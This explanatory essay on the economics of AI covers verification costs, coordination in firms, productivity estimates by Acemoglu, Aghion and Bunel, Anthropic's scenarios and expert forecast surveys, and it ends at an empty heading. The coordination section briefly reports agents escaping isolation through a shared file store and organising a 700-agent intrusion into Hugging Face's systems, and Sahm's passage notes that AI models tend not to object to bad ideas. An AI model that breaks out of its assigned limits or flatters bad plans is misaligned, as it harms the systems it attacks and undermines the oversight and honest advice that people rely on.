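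Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking will become the main limit on what AI contributes to the economy. Having AI do a task costs less as computing gets cheaper, but verifying the result takes human time and attention, the supply of which does not grow in the same way. They point out that the first popular uses of AI were chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more of their work becomes too expensive to check, even though it is cheap to produce. Firms may use it unchecked because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the damage.

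The best evidence for this comes from software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 300 million work events at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive, but only part of the gains reached the firms' output. With agents, code review was the obstacle, as reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. This evidence is more convincing than a theoretical model because it follows what people did. However, programming has an unusually formal review step, and other trades may check less.

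Human attention may not have to remain the limit. Programs already check many results in mathematics and coding, and AI could review AI. Catalini and colleagues call AI review a tempting shortcut that gives false confidence, because systems with similar training tend to miss the same errors. According to EconoTimes, the AI critics in Mollick's projects with Fable 5.2 found errors but did not check whether the work was too long, repetitive or dull.

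Costs of this sort are one reason firms often automate part of a task and stop. *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, by Krass, explains that Martin Fleming, Neil Thompson and their co-authors treat automation as a scale from none to full. Simple tasks with few parts suit full automation. On complex tasks, each further improvement in the AI costs more and saves less, so the cheapest choice is usually to leave the rest to a person. When the researchers applied this to computer vision, the work that was attractive to automate accounted for less than 4% of US pay. That figure should not be applied to language models, because a firm often has to build a vision system for its own products, whereas millions of customers share the cost of a chatbot. Fleming and Thompson themselves mention that sharing costs could make more tasks worth automating.

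The tasks that people keep also affect what a job pays, so two jobs can lose the same share of their tasks and change in opposite directions. In another paper that Krass describes, Thompson and David Autor compare two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over during the past forty years. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, so their work became more expert, and Autor and Thompson correctly predicted higher pay and fewer jobs. Inventory clerks kept the counting and weighing, and Autor and Thompson correctly predicted lower pay and more jobs.

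### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A new employee learns a lot that no manual contains, such as which client wants bad news by telephone, whose figures need a second look, and why the firm abandoned last year's plan. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that current models cannot learn on the job like this, and that this limits their use more than a lack of intelligence does. Sol Messing, who works on evaluation at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point in 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026). Before releasing a model, developers freeze its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Users can add information to the prompt instead, but Messing says too much of it confuses agents.

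The effect adds up over many repetitions. Suppose a supervisor spends an hour explaining things the first time an employee does a task, and a fifth less each time after that. The explanations take 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... hours, which never exceeds five, however often the employee does the task. A model that starts afresh needs the full hour every time, or 100 hours for 100 tasks. If the firm writes notes that replace 90% of the explanation, the model needs ten hours plus the time it takes to write the notes. If the notes replace only half, it needs 50 hours plus the writing time.

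The strength of Patel's argument therefore depends on how much of a firm's knowledge people can put into words. Autor's lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics* (2026), cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and people usually acquire it through immersion and practice. Some of what firms leave unwritten is tacit, but some is unwritten only because nobody had a reason to record it until employers wanted to use agents.

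Once knowledge is in the record, AI could share it better than any team of people. When one employee hands work to another, much of the context gets lost in the summary, but Imas and colleagues note that copies of one model can pass on entire files, intermediate results and everything else in their working memory. Catalini and colleagues expect the frozen model to be temporary because they think developers will combine live retrieval of information with continual learning, in which a model keeps what it learns from use. If that works well, the 100 hours of explanation could fall towards the employee's five, and every copy of the model would benefit from that explanation.

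### Two thresholds inside a firm

Most tests set one AI against one person, but customers buy from firms, and people in firms make up for each other's weaknesses. Imas and colleagues separate two abilities for this reason. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims use up the gains from dividing the work. In the example they work through, output per worker in a firm of m workers is:

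competence × exp(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(coordination − 1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the friction, which keeps growing as long as coordination is below 1. Output per worker peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1 − coordination) − 1 workers. With coordination at 0.75, a typical human level in the example, the best size is six workers. At 0.96, it would be about 43. Above 1, there is no best size because every added worker makes the others more productive, and a single firm could supply all of a large market.

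Six of the 14 people in the example are coders, who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six are writers, with the reverse scores. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but make teams work better. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5, against 1.8 for any of its members alone. This is how a group of people can beat an AI that is better than the average person. An experiment reported by 新智元 supports the idea. It tested 100 people in six subjects, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Copies of a single model, by contrast, all have the same weaknesses.

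| AI in the example | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Equal to the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, no better at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row, all 14 people still have work, but they earn 30 to 46% less because firms can copy an AI for the cost of computing and can't copy a person. In the third row, the coordinators earn more than the specialists, even though they come last on every test of individual skill. If AI's coordination rises above 1 instead, some of the coordinators lose their jobs and one giant AI firm takes over the large market. According to the model, better task scores have changed the economy so little so far because developers have raised competence much faster than coordination. Imas adds that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before employment.

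Some direct evidence suggests that AI agents coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which teams of agents failed 41 to 87% of tasks, and in which adding agents worsened performance on planning tasks by 39 to 70%. Most of that research is from 2025, which makes it old for judging what AI can do now. They also cite an incident in July 2026 in which agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared file store, turned it into a message board and organised a 700-agent intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents abandoned their assignments. But it is odd evidence that agents can't coordinate, because hundreds of them coordinated on a goal nobody had given them.

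Human organisations have a coordination problem with AI too. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives say a few teams of two or three people in almost every company have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the company as a whole has not. These teams finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people, and come into conflict with the legal, marketing and sales departments along the way. He writes that a company that gives AI to 10,000 employees has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation. Nobody has measured the gains these executives describe, but their accounts point to coordination between people as the bottleneck.

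### When the last step goes

Supporters of the rapid view can accept all of this and still expect fast change, because a bottleneck is also a task, and AI may learn it. Developers and investors also have the strongest reason to work on the tasks that limit the rest. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model AI that improves with data and find that when tasks depend closely on each other, investment flows to the tasks with the least data, because they hold back the others.

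Firms can also reorganise work to suit AI, whereas the calculations above all assume that the job stays the same while AI takes over parts of it. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, criticises most economic models for making the same assumption when firms that adopt AI are already removing layers of management. A company built around agents from the start might not need the handovers, meetings or approvals that limit an older competitor. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that once AI takes over some tasks, the remaining ones can grow or change, and new ones may appear. Today's tasks are therefore a poor guide to which steps will limit the work later.

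Under the bottleneck formula, if automated work takes no time, a worker produces 5 times as much when AI does 80% of her job, 10 times as much at 90% and 100 times as much at 99%. At 100%, the firm doesn't need her. She may therefore be most valuable shortly before she loses the job, as a reader of Imas's essay concluded about office workers. An employer also has more reason to automate a worker's last task than an earlier one. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. In the first, the worker has 19 other tasks and stays on the payroll. In the second, it is her last task, and the firm saves her whole salary. He therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about consultants, who do seven or eight kinds of work.

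Korinek and Suh found a similar sudden fall in wages across the whole economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In one of their examples, wages rise steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% soon after the share passes 83%. The example assumes abundant capital and tasks that depend strongly on each other, and the fall is smaller if capital is less abundant or the tasks are less dependent. In the 14-person economy, specialists can lose their jobs gradually or suddenly, depending on which AI ability improves. When Imas and colleagues hold AI's coordination at 0.96 and slowly raise its task skills, mixed firms let their specialists go gradually. When they instead fix task skills at 4 and raise coordination, all 12 specialists lose their work at once near 0.85, as AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones. This is well below the threshold of 1, so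 a sudden loss of jobs would not require AI that coordinates better than any human organisation.

An economy may not make such a jump all at once. Farboodi and colleagues find that even when full automation eventually arrives, the last part is always slow, because the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power law. Under one such law, that share might be 10% after ten years, 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty. Thompson and his co-authors had workers grade AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks and found broad, steady improvement, with few sudden leaps on particular tasks. But according to Gans and Goldfarb, firms can suddenly automate bundles of tasks even while the quality of the machines improves smoothly.

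How quickly AI automates whole jobs depends largely on whether different jobs share the same bottleneck. If the last task AI can't do is different for radiologists, lawyers and buyers, AI will learn these tasks in different years, and many small jumps will add up to gradual change, which fits the gradual view. But if one missing ability, such as learning on the job or coordinating with others, holds back most office work, a single advance could remove the obstacle in many occupations at about the same time, which fits the rapid view. No published measurement yet shows which case is closer to the truth.

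### Ten people instead of thirty-five

An argument among American economists in the autumn of 2026 shows how these mechanisms operate in one workplace. The Council of Economic Advisers is a White House office of about 35 people that advises the president on economics. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired it from 2013 to 2017, told Axios in October that, given a choice between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would regretfully take the AI. On 1 November, Furman (2026) went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, writing that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council did when he ran it.

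Doing most of the same work with ten people instead of 35 is a gain of about 3.5 times, close to the result of the first calculation in this section, where AI makes the work in 80% of the hours ten times faster. The claim is therefore less extreme than it sounded, and Furman says it is not complete automation. He bases the claim on the tasks each person does. As a junior member of the council in the 1990s, he analysed data, wrote memos and worked on speeches, and he thinks AI under senior direction could do 95% of that job. The other 5% was accompanying the chair, Joseph Stiglitz, on trips, and once finding him a clean tie. When Furman was chair, he briefed the president, testified to Congress and sat in meetings, none of which AI can do. For the same reason, he thinks the jobs of junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, are safer than those of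 some senior economists at his former office.

*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects objections from former colleagues. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said the work is highly tailored. White House officials want to know what a new statistic means for the president's agenda and for the day's trip to Iowa, and he doubts that AI will ever be good at reading a room. Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in the first Trump administration, has built AI tools at two federal offices. He said both offices ended up needing more economists because research became faster and better and officials asked for more of it. Mulligan's is the only reply based on what happened when an office tried using AI, but two offices run by an enthusiast are a small sample.

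Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who once worked for Furman, asked where senior economists would come from. She wrote that his 20 staff members went on to run Treasury policy and start research institutes. Catalini and colleagues, who call this problem the missing junior loop, argue that people learn to check expert work by first doing the routine part of it, so a firm that automates that part today will lack reviewers later. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, since a trained junior can leave for another firm, so it is a problem for the profession even if Furman is right about the office.

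Sahm later answered at more length in a Bloomberg column, which 凤凰网's *用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026) summarises. She thinks Furman put the task before the mission, and that the council's most important service is to stop bad ideas. Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel Prize, used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was to write a memo there in the 1960s opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Sahm finds that AI models tend not to object to bad ideas, whereas economists on loan from a university have little to lose by saying no. She accepts that AI would save time and provide another check on the figures.

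Furman's evidence about what AI can do comes mostly from his own experience. He has built a website of AI-written economic briefings and a program that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. No outside panel has compared this work with the council's. When Epoch AI's staff graded AI on their own research tasks, it did not meet their standard on any of them. Still, Furman knows from working there what the council's work required, and few of his critics denied that AI could now write most of its memos.

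Furman also distinguishes between reproducing what the council did and deciding what it should do next. He considers the second more important, and says it changes the issue from whether AI could replace people to whether it should. Sahm's favourite example is of this second kind of work. A magazine article had reported that nearly half of Americans could not find $400 for an emergency without borrowing or selling something, and the president wanted to know how this could still be true seven years into a recovery. Sahm and her colleagues searched every data set they could find and wrote several memos. AI would have sped up the data work, she writes in 凤凰网's account, but it could not have written a better answer, because nobody had one at the time. She kept thinking about the question, and some years later she was running the Federal Reserve survey that includes it.

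## Forecasts that hold AI fixed and forecasts that let it improve

Furman's claim concerned one office and the AI systems of autumn 2026. An economist forecasting AI's effect on the whole economy also has to pick a year and guess how good AI will be by then. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, by less than 1% over a decade. Two other economists put different numbers into his formula and got a gain ten times as large. In the most extreme of Anthropic's three scenarios, the gain is 13% by 2030.

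### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a result that economists call Hulten's theorem. When costs fall in one part of the economy, total factor productivity rises by roughly the size of the saving times that part's share of GDP. A 10% saving on tasks that make up 5% of GDP, for example, raises productivity by about 0.5%. For AI, this means multiplying four numbers:

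productivity gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost × saving on labour × labour's share of costs

MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists his values. Exposed tasks account for 20% of output, and firms would find AI profitable for 23% of that, or $4.60 of every $100 of output. AI cuts labour costs in these tasks by 27%, but labour is only 53.5% of their cost, so the total saving is 14.4%, or 66 cents. The gain over ten years is therefore 0.66%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

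The widely repeated claim that AI will take over 5% of jobs seems to come from the 4.6% estimate. That figure is a share of tasks by value, and it includes tasks in which AI only helps a worker.

The abstract of the April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives a slightly higher total of 0.71%, which comes from the same formula with a labour share of 57%. Acemoglu adds there that even this may be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, while many later uses will involve tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success. When he discounts for such tasks, his estimate falls to about 0.55%.

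The inputs come from the early 2020s. Acemoglu took the 20% from the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. The 23% comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues, which compared the cost of computer vision systems at the time with the wages they would save. The 27% is the average of two results, a 40% gain for professionals on writing tasks and a 14% gain for customer-service staff. The forecast for about 2034 therefore gives firms ten years to adopt AI but keeps its capabilities and cost at 2023 levels.

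### Ten times the gain from the same formula

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2025, and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France accepted the formula but disputed three of its inputs and replaced them. They kept the draft's labour share.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
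| Share of those where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Aghion and Bunel's best argument is that using the 23% for a ten-year forecast means assuming that the cost of AI will not fall for ten years. They cite an estimate that computing had been getting about 22% cheaper a year. At that rate, according to the same vision study, AI would be worth its cost in about half of the tasks within a decade. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%.

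They also read the experiments differently. Acemoglu had used the 14% gain that customer-service staff made in their first month with AI, but the gain later settled at around 25%. He had left out an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, because he considered its task too narrow. The average of 25%, 40% and 56% is about 40%.

The 60% figure is harder to defend. It comes from researchers who rated the abilities that jobs require rather than the tasks, and a measure that broad probably includes many tasks where AI saves little. It is also a share of US tasks, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the share of GDP is similar. They then assume that every task where using AI is profitable gets the saving that researchers measured on work well suited to AI.

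Only the 50% figure is based on AI improving over the decade. Using it in Acemoglu's formula, with everything else unchanged, raises his estimate from 0.66% to about 1.4%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of exposure measure, which economists could have disputed even if AI had stopped improving in 2024. Aghion and Bunel report that the formula gives anything from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, depending on which published inputs they use, so Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of their range.

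### Which of Acemoglu's inputs have aged

The 23% has aged worst. Because it describes vision systems, it was a doubtful guide to chatbots even in 2024.

The 20% now looks low too, because it is based on the 2023 rubric, which assumed a very limited chatbot. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that by late 2025 people were making significant use of Claude for tasks that account for about 14% of work in the US economy, counting tasks in which it only assists at half. They think AI does only about a tenth of the work within those tasks. That would be 1.4% of all work by mid-2026, or nearly a third of the 4.6% that Acemoglu expected after ten years. The definitions differ somewhat, so this shows only that adoption is probably faster than he expected.

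The evidence against Acemoglu's 27% is weaker. Estimates from conversations with Claude suggest that it makes people about five times as productive on the tasks they bring to it, but these estimates probably miss much of the time people spend checking and correcting its work. Korinek and colleagues start from gains of 35 to 57%, which is closer to what field trials have found. A 35% gain in productivity cuts the cost of a task by 26%, which is almost the same as Acemoglu's figure.

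In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55% over ten years, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He argues that automation raises productivity substantially only if machines do a task far more cheaply or far better than people, and that the cost of fitting AI into a firm can cancel out a small advantage. He told the Korean news site Digital Today that agents supplement particular tasks but do not take over jobs, since an X-ray technician, for example, handles 30 different tasks. He also pointed out that studies have yet to show a clear effect on employment.

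These are good reasons to doubt that jobs will disappear soon. They are weaker reasons to doubt the productivity estimate, because AI can save a lot of money on ten of the technician's tasks while she keeps her job. Employment in 2026 is poor evidence about 2034 for either side.

### A model in which AI's share of work grows

Korinek and colleagues wrote their model for the Anthropic Institute, which published it in September 2026. Anthropic sells the kind of AI that would do the automating, so it has an interest in how powerful and how manageable AI appears. Some of the model's starting values also come from data on how people use Claude. But the equations and parameters are public, so anyone can rerun the model with other numbers. Acemoglu and Autor were among the economists who commented on a draft, though nobody asked them to endorse the conclusions.

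The model divides work into tasks and each task into instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one particular contract is an instance. AI's effect on productivity is roughly:

productivity gain = 0.6 × share of tasks within AI's reach × share of their instances done with AI × gain on each instance

The 0.6 is labour's share of income. The formula is Acemoglu's in slightly different terms, except that the other factors can change from month to month. AI's reach and its use follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. Reach can eventually extend to all cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of US workers. In the substantial scenario, the calculation for 2030 is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.45 stands for a 57% rise in productivity, because the formula measures gains in logarithms.

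GDP rises by 8.3%, more than total factor productivity does, mainly because firms invest in extra machines and computing. Comparing that 8.3% with Acemoglu's 0.66% therefore exaggerates the disagreement, because his figure is for total factor productivity.

The rest of the model determines who gets the money and who loses work. When AI automates an instance, everything the firm used to pay a worker for it goes to the owners of capital, even if the firm saves only a little. New tasks for people return some of this income to workers. Cognitive workers whose tasks disappear have to look for jobs in other occupations, such as care assistant or electrician, and few can switch quickly. In normal times, only about one in seven unemployed people who find work moves between cognitive and other occupations. Cognitive workers' wages fall too slowly for firms to keep everyone, so firms lay some of them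 off.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automated share of the work done with AI | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
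| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive work, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

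In the modest scenario, productivity rises by about as much by 2030 as Acemoglu expects in ten years. MIT Stone Center calculates that the substantial scenario adds an average of 0.51 percentage points to annual productivity growth over six years, less than Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. That average greatly understates AI's later effect, because AI adds very little in the first two or three years. By the end of the period, productivity is growing at 2.3% a year, compared with 1% without AI.

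In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Total labour income is nearly the same as it would have been without AI, because workers get a much smaller share of a much larger economy. Almost all the gain goes to owners of capital. Wages for non-cognitive work rise by a third, because AI does not do that work and demand for it grows as the economy gets richer. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together, would replace the income that cognitive workers lose.

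### Which assumptions drive the spread

The productivity gain is about 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The share of work AI can do accounts for a factor of 2.5, how widely firms use it for a factor of 3, and the gain from each use for a factor of about 2.7. So up to 2030, how widely firms use AI matters at least as much as how much of their work it can do. The 2030 values for all three are assumptions. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and McCrory stresses in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that none of them is predetermined.

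Unemployment depends heavily on how fast wages fall, which has little to do with AI. Economists have no agreed value for this speed. The main version assumes that wages move halfway in a year to the level that would keep everyone employed. If wages adjusted at once, unemployment in the extreme scenario would be 3.1%, but cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI. If wages hardly adjusted, unemployment would be 15.2%, and those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI. Forecasts of high unemployment and forecasts of much lower pay for cognitive workers can therefore assume the same amount of automation.

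Average wages also depend on how easily the economy can add capital. In the main version of the extreme scenario, they are 9.7% higher than without AI. They are 9.2% lower if capital is much scarcer, and 30% higher if it is unlimited at today's rate of return. Korinek and colleagues assumed a fairly generous supply of capital because data centres take only a year or two to build and investors worldwide can fund them.

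Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that its extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement. But its model contains no process by which AI research speeds up AI, so self-improvement is reflected only in the numbers chosen for the scenario. In the model, better AI raises spending on research in general, which adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030. The model can show what an economy with self-improving AI might look like, but not whether or when that AI will arrive.

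Some economists who read the draft thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data, and some doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all. Anthropic acknowledges that these objections are unresolved.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. But respondents were deeply split. About 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

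### Diffusion runs on its own clock

AI can improve quickly while firms change slowly, as they did with electricity. Aghion and Bunel put the delay between the invention and the productivity gains at about thirty years. In early factories, one long shaft, turned by water or steam, drove all the machines, so they had to stand where it could reach them. Owners who first bought electric power mostly kept this layout. The gains came in the 1910s, when small motors let each machine run by itself. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line.

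Aghion and Bunel infer from this that AI's gains should arrive within a few years of 2024, because machine learning took off in the 1990s. That date depends on the starting year, and counting thirty years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s. Supporters of the gradual and rapid views can both cite electricity, so the analogy gives little reason to prefer either.

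Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. A firm of 100 people might take ten of them off their normal work for two years to clean up its records, retrain staff and redesign its procedures around AI. Its output would fall by 10% while its wage bill stayed the same, so its measured productivity would fall by 10%. In the third year, all 100 would be back at work and producing 20% more than before. The new procedures and skills developed in the first two years are valuable, but national accounts mostly do not count them as output. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve.

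The J-curve is a plausible explanation for weak productivity figures early in the spread of AI. But a technology that never raises productivity would also produce weak figures in that period, so the explanation is convincing only where there is evidence of reorganisation, such as a firm's spending on training and new systems.

Many people expect AI to spread faster than electricity did because it comes as software. Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild their factories, but office workers can use AI on the computers they already have. A developer can also give every customer a better model overnight. Agents might even do some of the reorganising, such as writing the programs that connect AI to a company's records.

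The figures on adoption support the first half of this argument better than the second. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, and these firms employed 32% of workers. Korinek and colleagues warn that such figures overstate AI's share of the work, since adopters use it for few tasks and only some of the time. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), likewise finds that use is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity still appears small. Software gets AI to workers quickly, but firms still have to redesign the work, much as in electrification, where the electric motor was not the slow part.

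An economist can therefore expect very fast progress in AI and moderate economic growth. Ben Moll, of the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas take this view in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They write that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but that AI will affect growth with "long and variable lags". They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy, people to keep spending heavily on what it produces, and firms to find enough buyers to justify investing. AI would also have to speed up research enormously without causing cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain.

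Their baseline is still large. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, and one that grows by 16.6% becomes ten times as large. Moll and Imas suggest that people first estimate how rich a country will be in 15 years and then work out the growth rate, since most would arrive at a much lower rate that way. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

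### The same AI after two years and after ten

The table below uses the formula from the Anthropic model to show how much the forecast date matters. AI's reach and its gain on each instance follow the curves of the substantial scenario, extended beyond 2030. With fast diffusion, as in the substantial scenario, firms use AI for 24% of the work within its reach after two years and 95% after ten. With slow diffusion, as in the modest scenario, they use it for 15% after two years and 53% after ten. In one column, included for comparison, AI stays at its mid-2026 level and only its use grows.

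| Years after mid-2026 | Tasks within reach if AI improves | Productivity gain: AI frozen, fast diffusion | Productivity gain: AI improves, slow diffusion | Productivity gain: AI improves, fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 22% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 38% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 55% | 2.8% | 11% | 20% |

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, partly because robots could change everything after that, so the last two rows are only an illustration. The simple formula also slightly overstates large gains. But an economist looking at this economy in 2028 would struggle to tell the columns apart, because the largest difference is 0.6 points over two years, and productivity statistics often move by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI.

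Slow adoption lowers the forecast gain by 2036 from 20% to 11%, while holding AI fixed lowers it to 2.8%, about a seventh of the original figure. Up to 2030, assumptions about adoption affect the forecasts about as much as assumptions about AI's capabilities. Over ten years, capabilities matter more because even slow adopters partly catch up. An economist who expects AI to improve very little after 2026 can therefore accept the fast adoption curve and still forecast a small effect.

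## What experts forecast and how their forecasts have fared

The most detailed survey on why experts' ten-year economic forecasts differ found that economists who gave similar odds of fast progress in AI still disagreed about what it would do to growth and employment. Disagreement about how much AI will improve was not the main reason their forecasts differed. Forecasts of AI progress and its economic effects call for caution, because forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated how fast AI improves, and have misjudged what employers would do with it.

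### Three versions of 2030

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts worked at AI companies or think tanks, and most of the accurate forecasters had ranked in the top 2% of a large forecasting tournament. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the economists and AI experts they contacted finished it. The researchers also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of the 69 economists came from that group.

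Respondents read descriptions of three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
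- Rapid progress: No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. Agents can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can do the dishes in any home faster than most people.

These descriptions cover only what AI can do about as cheaply and reliably as a professional. Respondents had to judge for themselves how widely firms would use it. On average, they gave the three levels these probabilities:

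| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Accurate forecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The groups' forecasts were similar. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61%, AI experts 62%, the accurate forecasters 55% and the public 59%. Individuals differed much more. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

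### Big advances in AI, small changes in the economy

The economists forecast much less dramatic change in the economy than in AI. The table gives their median forecasts, first accounting for their uncertainty about AI and then assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. Growth rates are yearly averages over the preceding five years.

| | Recent figure | 2030 | 2030, rapid progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid progress |
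|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10% | 24% | 40% | 62% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The economists attributed the small effects mostly to slow diffusion, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suspect that some respondents also stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

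An extra percentage point of annual growth would make the US economy about a quarter larger by 2050. By 2030, though, the economists' growth rates would make GDP only about 6.5% larger with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, AI adds 8.3% to GDP by 2030 in the "substantial" case and 32% in the "extreme" one. So the economists expect AI that surpasses most professionals to produce an economy like the one Korinek and his colleagues describe for much weaker AI.

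The economists expected unemployment of 6% in 2030 if progress is rapid, only one point higher than their forecast without that assumption. Even the AI experts, assuming rapid progress, expected 8% in 2050, below the 10 to 20% that Amodei thought possible by 2030. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If 55% of adults are in the labour force in 2050 and 6% of those are unemployed, about 52% of adults have jobs. The economists' forecasts for slow progress imply about 56%. Karger and colleagues estimated that the difference in labour force participation amounts to roughly ten million jobs.

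The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters were. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist's 80% range for economic growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7% a year, from disappointing growth to a boom without precedent in a rich country of this size.

### Where the disagreement comes from

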